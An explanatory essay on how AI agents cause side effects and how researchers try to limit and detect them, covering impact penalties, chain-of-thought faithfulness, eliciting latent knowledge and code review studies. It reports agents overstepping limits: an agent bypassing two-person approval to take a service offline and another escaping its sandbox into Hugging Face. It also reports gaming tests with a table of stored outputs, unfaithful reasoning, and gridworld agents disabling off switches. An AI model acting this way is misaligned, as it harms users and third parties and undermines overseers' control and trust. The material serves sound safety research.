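An agent's side effects can harm people other than the person who gave it the task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found 12 kinds of failure in the interaction between people and agents. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. But the incidents with more independent agents included actions that nobody could undo and harm to people who had never used the agent. In one, Amazon's agent Kiro was fixing a bug with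 access rights inherited from an engineer. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was evaluating on a test task escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' investigations connected.

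### Mistakes and unintended behaviour

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates unintended behaviour from general mistakes. To count as unintended, behaviour must be unsafe, depart from what the user intended, arise from a harmless request in a harmless environment, and be directed at the harmful outcome. An agent shows unintended behaviour if it decides to delete a file because it thinks that "clean up" includes it. If it means to save the file but clicks "Delete", it has made a general mistake, which a more capable agent would probably avoid.

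The main example concerns SSH, the remote login protocol. A user wants to create an account with restricted access. The agent creates the account but also enables password login for every user on the computer, which makes the whole machine easier to attack. A test that checks whether the new user can log in would still pass. The agent made the change deliberately because it had wrongly concluded that the task required it.

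The researchers separate this from a slip by reading the agent's chain of thought for signs that it planned the harmful action. They acknowledge that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Developers may need different remedies for the two, but either can destroy a user's data, and the filesystem study counts both. In one of its cases, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is the shell's abbreviation for that directory. Jones and colleagues would call that a general mistake.

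The experiment searched for requests that lead to unintended behaviour. It started from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and reworded the request slightly to make them more likely. Other models checked that the new request sounded realistic, had a safe interpretation and didn't ask for the harm. This produced 361 starting requests. An agent then carried out each request while language models examined its actions for harm. If they found none, the system reworded the request and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

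The table shows how many of the starting requests eventually led to harm, when GPT-5 did the rewording.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The figures for Haiku and Operator include only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The Opus figures come from a random sample of 120 starting requests.

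These percentages count successes over repeated attempts, so they are not the chance that an ordinary request will cause harm. Repetition makes a rare result more likely to appear at least once, as it does with test suites, and this system also used each failure to choose its next wording. Between 69% and 86% of the successes required at least one rewording of the starting request.

The automatic judges also overstate the harm. Human reviewers confirmed harm in 79.5% of the cases they checked that the judges had labelled harmful. The judges found harm for 93.3% of a set of especially risky operating-system requests that GPT-5 had reworded for Claude 4.5 Opus, but the reviewers confirmed it for only 56.7%. The judges rarely missed harm, however. The reviewers agreed with them on 98% of the 50 sampled runs they had labelled harmless.

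The experiment shows that realistic requests can lead capable agents to do serious damage without any attacker. The researchers also gave 117 human-verified requests to seven more agents, running each request three times. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests caused harm at least once. Vague cleanup requests, for example, led agents to delete too much. When a request did not state limits, agents did not reliably preserve data or change only the part of the system that needed it.

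### Penalising change instead of listing harms

A user could add rules to every request, such as one against deleting photographs and another about password settings, but these rules would cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for its actions, have tried to avoid listing harms by penalizing change of any kind. The more the agent changes the world, the more they subtract from its reward. This is one way to implement the remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered, in which the agent leaves every omitted quantity alone.

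*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the aim with two examples. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase instead of knocking it over to take the shortest route, but an agent making an omelette must be allowed to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the omelette. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette if it is larger than the gain from the shortcut and smaller than the reward for the omelette.

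After each step, the agent therefore receives

reward − β · d(*s*; *s*′)

Here *s* is the current state of the world and *s*′ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation d measures the difference between them, and β sets how large the penalty for that difference is.

One might measure d by asking whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes the return impossible. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Write R(*x*; *y*) for the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In the simplest version, in a world without chance, it is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *y* in any number of steps and 0 if it cannot. If S is the set of all states and |S| is their number, then

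d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(*s*′; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0)

where the sum runs over every state *y* in S. The "max" means that the agent pays for the options it removes but gets no credit for new ones.

Suppose the room has five squares where the agent can stand, and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes 10 states. If the agent does nothing, it can reach all 10 later, since it can walk anywhere and could still break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only the five states with a broken vase. The reachability of each of the other five falls from 1 to 0, so the average loss across the 10 states is 5/10 = 0.5.

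Suppose also that each of the detour's two extra steps reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and that the penalty applies once. With β = 1, breaking the vase reduces the reward by 0.5 and the detour reduces it by 0.2, so the agent walks around the vase. With β = 0.2, breaking the vase reduces the reward by only 0.1, so the agent takes the shortcut. The designer has to choose β without knowing every side effect it must prevent. A high β can also block useful work. If making an omelette removes half of the reachable states and earns a reward of 0.3, an agent with β = 1 won't make it.

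The measure depends on how the designer describes the world. In a room with many vases, breaking one carries a penalty of 0.5, because half of the possible arrangements include that vase intact and can no longer be reached. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking three raises it to 0.875. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. The owner of the vases would probably not value them this way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but then people again have to do some of the work of specifying what matters.

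### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure called attainable utility preservation. It asks how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. For auxiliary goal *i*, let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect under that goal, with later rewards counting for less, if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then does its best. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

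penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

scale(*s*) = Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

and the agent receives

reward(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The number λ has the same role as β. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the vase example, the agent might have two auxiliary goals, polishing the vase and standing by the window. If it does nothing, it could later collect a reward of 8 for the vase or 10 for the window. If it breaks the vase, it could collect 0 for the vase or 10 for the window. The penalty is 8, the scale is 18, and with λ = 1 the agent loses 8/18, or about 0.44.

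The designer doesn't need to know that people care about the vase. Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary goals at random, usually 30, and found that five were enough in a small test world. They argue that this works because serious damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. A broken machine can't make any of its products, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve what people need for theirs.

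The formula uses the absolute difference, so it also penalizes the agent for becoming *more* able to achieve the auxiliary goals. This matters when people are about to switch the agent off. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to achieve most goals. A formula that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for disabling the switch. But counting gains also discourages useful changes, since building a new tool makes an agent better at many things.

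Finishing the task can itself count as a large change. In the 2019 experiments, each run ended when the agent reached its target, after which it could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Reaching the target therefore brought a penalty equal to the whole scale. Since the reward for the target was 1, the agent received 1 − λ in total, and when λ was above 1 it never went to the target.

### Compared with what?

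Either measure needs a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can make an agent cause harm that it would otherwise have avoided. Researchers have compared three baselines.

| Baseline | The state it represents | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
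| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects unless the designer adds a forecast |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a simulated restaurant. A plate of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a target square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent cannot restore the starting state. When the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility as its measure, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. An agent without a penalty left the sushi alone most of the time.

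The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails in another test, where a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

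Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. But if the agent puts a safe vase *onto* the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To include the broken vase in the comparison, the designer has to simulate what would happen next if the agent stopped acting, both with and without its latest action.

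In small simulated worlds, stepwise inaction worked well with both relative reachability and attainable utility. Turner and colleagues ran five tests, including pushing a crate into a corner and disabling an off switch. A version of attainable utility preservation that planned ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and a penalty only for losses, failed two. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to that baseline and penalty, and expect relative reachability would also pass all five with the choices they made for attainable utility preservation. A version of their method that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test because it didn't look far enough ahead.

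Even this baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might judge letting go of the wheel to be the least disruptive action. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then somebody has to define the safe default for each kind of task.

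### SafeLife

The early test worlds were tiny. The exact version of relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impossible in a large world. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in a more complicated world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to the number of living cells around it. Even a small disturbance can spread across the grid.

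An agent in SafeLife earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which have no effect on the reward. After a run, the researchers let the world continue for 1,000 steps and record the average distribution of green cells. They do the same for a run in which the agent did nothing, then calculate how much one distribution would have to change to match the other. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the wait lets the world settle and can reveal effects that appear long after the agent has stopped.

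The agents learned the tasks but destroyed many green patterns. Side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents stopped moving randomly. After that, the agents became better at the tasks without becoming safer.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It reduced the damage somewhat in worlds that were otherwise still, but when the penalty was large, the agents stopped completing their tasks. It worked badly in worlds with spawners, cells that keep producing new life at random. The agents tended to destroy the spawners to stop the grid from changing, much as the other agent had removed the sushi.

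Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agent first explored at random. A neural network learned from the agent's observations to summarise the scene as a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. They compared the agent with one that used the same learning method without a penalty.

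| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns among a few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results show that an agent can sometimes avoid damage without losing reward, even when nobody has told it which patterns matter. The method worked less well in worlds without spawners. On two of those tasks, the simple penalty for changed cells prevented more damage, although it also reduced the reward. The researchers tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in, and agents trained on more worlds tended to do more damage. When the researchers set λ too high, the agent stopped moving.

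The penalty also prevents damage only after the agent has learned to avoid being penalized. During training, the agent can still break things, which is harmless in a game but not on a company's live database.

### Penalties for language-model agents

A coding agent's world is much harder to describe than a grid, but some of the principle carries over well. Deleting the only copy of a file would incur a large penalty because it removes many options, while overwriting a file that has a backup would incur a small one. Leaks are harder to catch, because an agent that emails a customer list to a stranger can still do almost everything it could before. Relative reachability penalizes the leak only if the description of the world includes who has seen the list, and attainable utility preservation penalizes it only if some auxiliary goal depends on the list staying private.

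*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The penalty grows as an action's scores move further from those of a cautious default action, and the system becomes stricter after each harmful result and more lenient after each safe one. In a modified version of SWE-bench, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm, and the rate of harm stayed close to the target. But the system can respond only to harm it observes, so someone still has to define what counts as harm and detect it. A target rate is also a poor safeguard when a single deletion could be permanent.

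Zhong and colleagues took another approach and gave agents better information about their own side effects. Their filesystem, YoloFS, shows the agent which files each command changed and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so only the user could have recognised them as harmful.

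## Whether understanding the reasoning would reveal the harm

A user may recognise damage that an agent thinks is part of its task. One possible safeguard is therefore for a person to understand why the agent took each step, since they might object to something nobody had thought to forbid.

### Three premises

The safeguard works only if three things are true:

1. The reasoning that the person reads is the reasoning that produced the work.
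2. The harm is represented in the reasoning that produced the work.
3. The person recognises the harm on reading about it.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold. Take the agent that deletes a folder to free disk space and destroys the only copy of a developer's photographs. If the agent saw the photographs but wrote that it had removed temporary files, the first premise fails because the developer reads a false account. If the agent never looked inside and assumed that the folder held old downloads, its account is honest, but the second premise fails because the photographs appear nowhere in its reasoning. If the agent wrote plainly that it would delete 40 gigabytes of photographs, but the reader was a contractor who assumed they were test images, only the third premise fails.

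Experiments on language models give good reason to doubt the first premise. A common method is to add a hint to a question, find the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. Rates were higher in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), where one small model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of such cases and another in 54.3%. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on one task does not carry over to the next.

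Jia and colleagues also define what a faithful chain of thought would have to be. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. H measures uncertainty and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. They require three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who has read C can predict the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so once C is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
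- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing C changes the answer.

A hint that changes the answer without appearing in C violates completeness. An explanation that the model makes up to fit an answer it would have given anyway violates necessity, even if it sounds right.

All three properties concern the answer, so a chain of thought can satisfy them all and still omit anything that had no influence on the answer. Even a perfectly faithful account can therefore leave out a harm, depending on the part the harm plays in the reasoning.

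### Where the harm sits in the reasoning

| Kind of harm | Its relation to the work | Does a faithful account mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The work succeeds because of it | Yes |
| Known by-product | The author knows about it, but success doesn't depend on it | Not necessarily |
| Derivable consequence | It follows from the plan and available facts, but the author hasn't worked it out | No, but a reader can derive it |
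| Unknown harm | It depends on facts that nobody has yet | No |

The C "compiler" that Codex built around a table of stored outputs is an example of a harmful means. Anyone truthfully explaining why it passed nearly all the visible tests would have to mention the table.

One action can involve both a means and a side effect. The agent deleted the folder to free disk space, so a faithful account has to include the deletion. Losing the photographs was a side effect, because deleting any other 40 gigabytes would have freed the same space. Even an agent that knew about the photographs could therefore fully explain how it succeeded without mentioning them.

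### A by-product the cameras do not show

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. People judge by the predicted footage because many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow.

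A plan could therefore score well by replacing the diamond with a convincing fake. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor would in some sense "know" about the fake, since it could hardly predict the footage correctly otherwise. But here the fake is a means to the high score. The camera still shows a diamond because of the fake, so a faithful explanation of the footage would have to include it.

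A small change to the example makes the harm a by-product. Suppose the plan fills the vault with fog, the robber gives up, and the real diamond stays where it is. The fog then leaves through a vent into a corridor without cameras, where it suffocates a guard. The predictor computes what happens in the corridor, so its footage of the next patrol correctly omits the guard. The system's explanation of its success could be that the fog hid the diamond, the robber left and the air cleared. That explanation would be true and would account for the diamond's safety without mentioning the guard.

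This explanation can be complete under Jia and colleagues' definition, which requires a mention of the guard only if the danger to the guard could have changed the system's plan. A system that would have chosen another plan to spare the guard therefore has to mention the guard. But a system that is indifferent to the guard would have chosen the same plan with the corridor empty, so its explanation can leave the guard out, even though this is the system that most needs checking.

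People could ask the system directly whether anyone was hurt. Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an added part that answers questions using what the predictor has computed. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates the predictor's information into an answer. The other gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions. Both are right in simple cases, but in the fog case the first reports that the guard is dead and the second reports that nobody was hurt.

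If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training even favours the second reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes. The training cases could be made harder by having someone operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then supply the true answers. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer could learn to see through every trick a human can devise and still miss one that relies on physics no human understands.

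This is a worst-case analysis. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of one plausible situation in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show how likely a dishonest reporter is. Later experiments are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong. But the researchers chose the questions, and in the vault someone would still have to think of asking about the corridor.

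### A lockout that follows from the plan

The agent in the next example hides nothing and doesn't know about the harm. An online shop's developers ask it to store prices with more decimal places. The agent writes this plan and carries it out:

1. Create a new price table with room for more decimals.
2. Copy every row into it.
3. Delete the old table.
4. Give the new table the old name.

The agent then checks that every row is present and that the shop's own queries return the right prices. All the checks pass, and the change is correct. Three weeks later, the billing team tries to prepare its monthly invoices, and the database denies the team access to the prices.

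The lockout follows from the plan and two facts: the billing team had permission to read the old table, and this database attaches permissions to the table itself, not to its name, so deleting the table deletes them. Nobody gave the team permission to read the new table, which at first only its owner can read. The agent's checks missed this because they ran under the owner's account.

The agent could have found both facts, one in the manual and the other in the database's list of permissions, but it never put them together. A reader of the plan would have to do that, and the knowledge may be spread across several people, as with the handbrake and the air conditioning. The shop's developers know how permissions work, and the billing team knows that it reads the table.

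The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a review of how governments responded to early warnings about hazards, calls this "institutional ignorance". The information exists somewhere in society, but the people making the decision don't have it. The agency recommends better communication, which here would mean showing the plan to the billing team.

Even a reader with all the facts has to decide which consequences to check. The same plan means that the database will briefly need room for two copies of the prices, the next backup will include a new table, and any query running during the deletion may fail. Most consequences of most plans are harmless, and no reader can work through them all.

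### A harm that nobody could have read about

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people, catch fire or explode if they leaked. Around 1930, General Motors asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find a replacement. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, later recalled in *Twice in a Lifetime* that under the written specification, the new gas had to be non-inflammable, non-toxic and non-irritating, and should not be expensive.

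Midgley and a colleague, Albert Henne, made a series of compounds and, according to Invention & Technology, tested each for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties. They settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. It met the specification and was much safer in a kitchen than the gases it replaced. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam as well. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, gives the yearly production of the two main CFCs as about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 and more than 800,000 in 1974.

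By then the gases had spread through the lower atmosphere. The British scientist James Lovelock measured them on a voyage towards Antarctica, hoping to use them to trace how air moves. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his 1973 paper, which described their presence in the air as "no conceivable hazard". They seemed harmless because they reacted with almost nothing.

The chemist Sherwood Rowland had heard of Lovelock's measurements and wondered what eventually happened to such a gas. In Rowland (1985), in *Methane and Chlorocarbons in the Earth's Atmosphere*, he describes how he and Mario Molina ruled out the usual possibilities. Sunlight in the lower atmosphere doesn't break CFCs down, rain doesn't wash them out, and they don't react with hydroxyl, which removes many other gases. They must therefore last for decades and slowly rise. At around 30 kilometres they meet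 ultraviolet light strong enough to split them, which releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone, and the second frees the chlorine atom to start again. Rowland estimated that one chlorine atom could convert about 100,000 molecules of ozone and atomic oxygen into ordinary oxygen before it left the atmosphere. High-altitude ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so losing it would endanger most life on land.

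Molina and Rowland published this prediction in 1974. Even a complete and honest record of Midgley's reasoning in 1930 could not have contained it, and no reader at the time could have supplied it. The European Environment Agency writes that before 1974 nobody appreciated even the possibility of an ozone hole. It calls this "societal ignorance", which better communication cannot fix because nobody has the missing information.

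The harm stayed unknown even though it was not hard to work out. Schummer reports that Molina and Rowland needed only four months, because others had already published all the data they required. Nobody had noticed that the harm could be derived from data available before 1974. Lovelock knew in 1973 that the gases were everywhere and that nothing seemed to remove them, yet he concluded that they were harmless.

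Schummer suggests that chemists missed the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer partly because many believed that a compound's molecular structure was all they needed to know about it. CFC molecules are simple, so chemists thought they understood them perfectly. That made them confident about the effects of CFCs without considering where the molecules would go and what they would encounter there, which the damage also depends on.

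### What a reader can add

A specification lists conditions that somebody thought of beforehand, whereas a reader can react to the work itself. Mathematicians who saw a famous Erdős problem solved in a few lines suspected a flaw in the problem statement, although they had no rule for distrusting short proofs. A reader also knows many things that nobody would put in a specification, such as that people sleep in corridors and that invoices go out at the end of the month.

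A reader can ask a useful question without having any particular harm in mind, such as where the fog goes when it leaves the vault, who else reads this table, or what happens to the gas after somebody throws the refrigerator away. Rowland asked that kind of question about CFCs and found the danger by following the answer. The explanation often gives the reader a place to start. If it says the air cleared, the reader can ask where the fog went, even though the explanation doesn't mention the guard.

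The same question would have achieved less in 1930. Nobody could have predicted what would happen to the ozone layer, but chemists could have said that CFCs were new, would last a very long time and would spread. The European Environment Agency treats novelty, persistence and spread as warning signs that people could have recognised from the start. If such a substance turns out to be harmful, the harm will be widespread and will take decades to go away. But the stability that made CFCs persistent also made them safe to have at home. Anyone who objected to them in 1930 would have been defending gases known to poison people, without being able to name a danger from CFCs.

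Readers can also ask a model how its answer would change if the facts were different, then change the facts and see. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers alter the factors that the chain of thought presented as decisive and check whether the new answer fits the reasoning. If the vault system's stated reason for choosing fog was that the robber was unarmed, they could run it again with an armed robber. This can expose a false explanation, but it tests only factors the model mentioned, so it won't draw attention to the guard.

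### Approving steps instead of results

Readers could also judge each step as it is proposed, during training as well as afterwards. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who led the research organisation Ought, argue for this in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). They distinguish two ways to build a machine-learning system. Under outcome supervision, people reward the system for its final results. Under process supervision, people divide the task into steps that a person can understand and supervise the reasoning in each step directly.

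Suppose a company wants an AI system to advise it on hiring and new products. With outcome supervision, the company trains the system on later profits, so the system learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. With process supervision, the company trains the system to recommend what a careful manager would approve beforehand.

Stuhlmüller and Byun start from the premise that nobody can write down an objective such as "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them", so developers rely on proxies. They argue that more capable systems will find ways to raise these proxies that people would hate, such as tampering with the sensors. Under process supervision, a reviewer judges each step on its own merits, not by its effect on the final score. A reviewer who saw Codex propose a table of stored outputs would have rejected it, however much it raised the pass rate.

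This works well against harmful means because it removes the reason for choosing them, but it does less about the other kinds. The four steps of the database plan all look sensible, and a reviewer who didn't know about the billing team would approve each of them. Every step in Midgley's work would also have passed review.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect developers to be tempted away from process supervision. A developer who starts with well-understood steps can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it, but the steps may then no longer mean what they used to. They point out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. *Lie to Me*, however, cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which process supervision beat outcome supervision on mathematical reasoning. But a mathematician can usually tell whether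 a step in a calculation is right without knowing anything about the world outside it, while judging whether it's right to delete a table requires that outside knowledge.

### Too much to read, and too easy to believe

All of these replies depend on somebody having enough time. Suppose a careful reader can follow 200 lines of code an hour. The C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote has 186,000 lines, so reading it once would take 930 hours, or about 23 working weeks. Reading only the agent's explanation is quicker, but the reader then depends on what the agent included. This is why Lahiri and others would rather rely on proof.

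For some systems, a readable explanation may also be much harder to produce than the result. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might cost far less than training one that can also explain why proteins fold as they do. A developer who insisted on the explanation could then fall behind one who didn't.

An explanation can also convince a reader without informing them. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing the visible tests. They wanted to prevent a model from writing a program that looks up the tests' answers in a table while describing a genuine search for the bug in its chain of thought. That description would look sound to a reader, but it wouldn't explain the program. When the researchers changed the training to discourage the model from taking its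 answer directly from the prompt, such shortcuts became more visible in the chain of thought. But that method concerns what determines the answer, so it gives no reason to expect a by-product like the guard's death to become more visible too.

If developers reward a model whenever a reader approves of its reasoning, that approval becomes a proxy, and the earlier formula for the value of a passed test applies to it. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are right and the reader approves all of those, along with half of the wrong ones. Then 33% of the approved attempts are right. If the agent learns to explain its wrong attempts so well that the reader approves 90% of them, that share falls to about 22%, barely above the 20% expected with no reader.

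## Evidence on what readers of code and reasoning catch

A reader who knew that the billing team used the old price table could have prevented the lockout. People sometimes notice what the checks miss. METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed their tests, and Philipp's reviewer saw that an agent had marked statements as accepted without proof. Most experiments that measure how often readers catch such problems give them work with known faults and count how many they find, so the results depend on how the researchers learned of the faults.

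### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 32 professional programmers and 42 students to look for faults in programs of 145 to 365 lines. The four programs contained 34 faults. More than half were mistakes that the original programmers had really made, and the rest included some that the researchers had planted. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program:

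- Code readers worked out what each small part of the program did, combined the parts into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. They never ran the program.
- Functional testers designed tests from the specification without seeing the code.
- Structural testers designed tests that would run every statement in the code, then compared the output with the specification.

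The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. Reading did better even though the professionals mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the programs had no comments to help a reader. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing.

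The methods also found different faults. The table shows the average share that all the participants found in three categories.

| Type of fault | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: part of the program wrongly assumes something about what lies outside it | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control: the program takes the wrong path | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Omission: the code lacks something it needs | 56% | 61% | 39% |

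One interface fault was in a program that maintained a database of references. The program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored any genuine record with that key and every record after it. A tester would find this only by happening to enter "ZZZ", but a reader can see the assumption in the code. Of the faults in this experiment, interface faults most resemble the false domain assumptions that have caused accidents. Reading was the best way to find them, but the readers still missed more than half.

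The "omission" row covers things missing from the code, so it is less relevant than it sounds. Basili and Selby did not test for anything missing from the specification. All participants had a specification to compare the program with, so the experiment measured how well people verify a program but did not measure how well they validate its specification.

Testers also overlooked visible faults. Their tests made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but they noticed only about 70% of those. One program printed "to long" instead of "too long" in an error message. In 73% of the tests of that program, the message appeared and the tester did not report the misspelling. Perhaps the testers saw it and thought it too trivial to mention, but people checking a calculation may also pay little attention to anything else on the screen.

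The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%. The readers' estimates correlated best with their actual results (0.79), while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to how many faults they had found. Someone who has read a program closely may therefore have a better idea of how much they missed than a functional tester does, at least when the program is short enough to read in an afternoon.

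### AI reviewers

AI agents now review much of the code that people have no time to read. Two experiments from October 2026 give very different impressions of how well they do it.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents on reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The changes contained bugs that people had already found, either before or after the change was merged into the program. A bug counted as caught if it appeared among an agent's five most important findings. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those found later. The second figure is more useful because those bugs had got past whatever checks people made before the merge. The average of the two was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Combining the findings of human and AI reviewers would have caught 82.1%. The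 agents did worse on large industrial programs.

In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched a project's entire code repository for bugs that its maintainers had later fixed. When asked simply for an audit, the agents reported only a handful of findings and recovered under 1% of those bugs. With a harness to guide the search, the best of ten models recovered 20.8%.

A likely reason for the difference is that the reviewer of a pull request knows which lines changed and often why, while an agent auditing a repository has to decide where to look. Auditing is closer to looking for side effects, because a change can do damage in code that nobody edited.

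No agent in *PROBE* had a precision above 8.1%, so at least 91.9% of each agent's reports did not match a bug the maintainers had fixed. Some of those reports were still correct. *PROBE* concludes that agents find real bugs, but mostly different ones from the ones maintainers fix. For example, local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, made up a larger share of the agents' reports than of the maintainers' fixes.

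An earlier comparison also found little overlap between human and AI reviewers. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) classified 447 comments in which human reviewers had suggested improvements, then asked ChatGPT to review the same changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that the human reviewers had made. It also raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. The comments were about code quality in general, so the 10% is not comparable with the detection rates for bugs.

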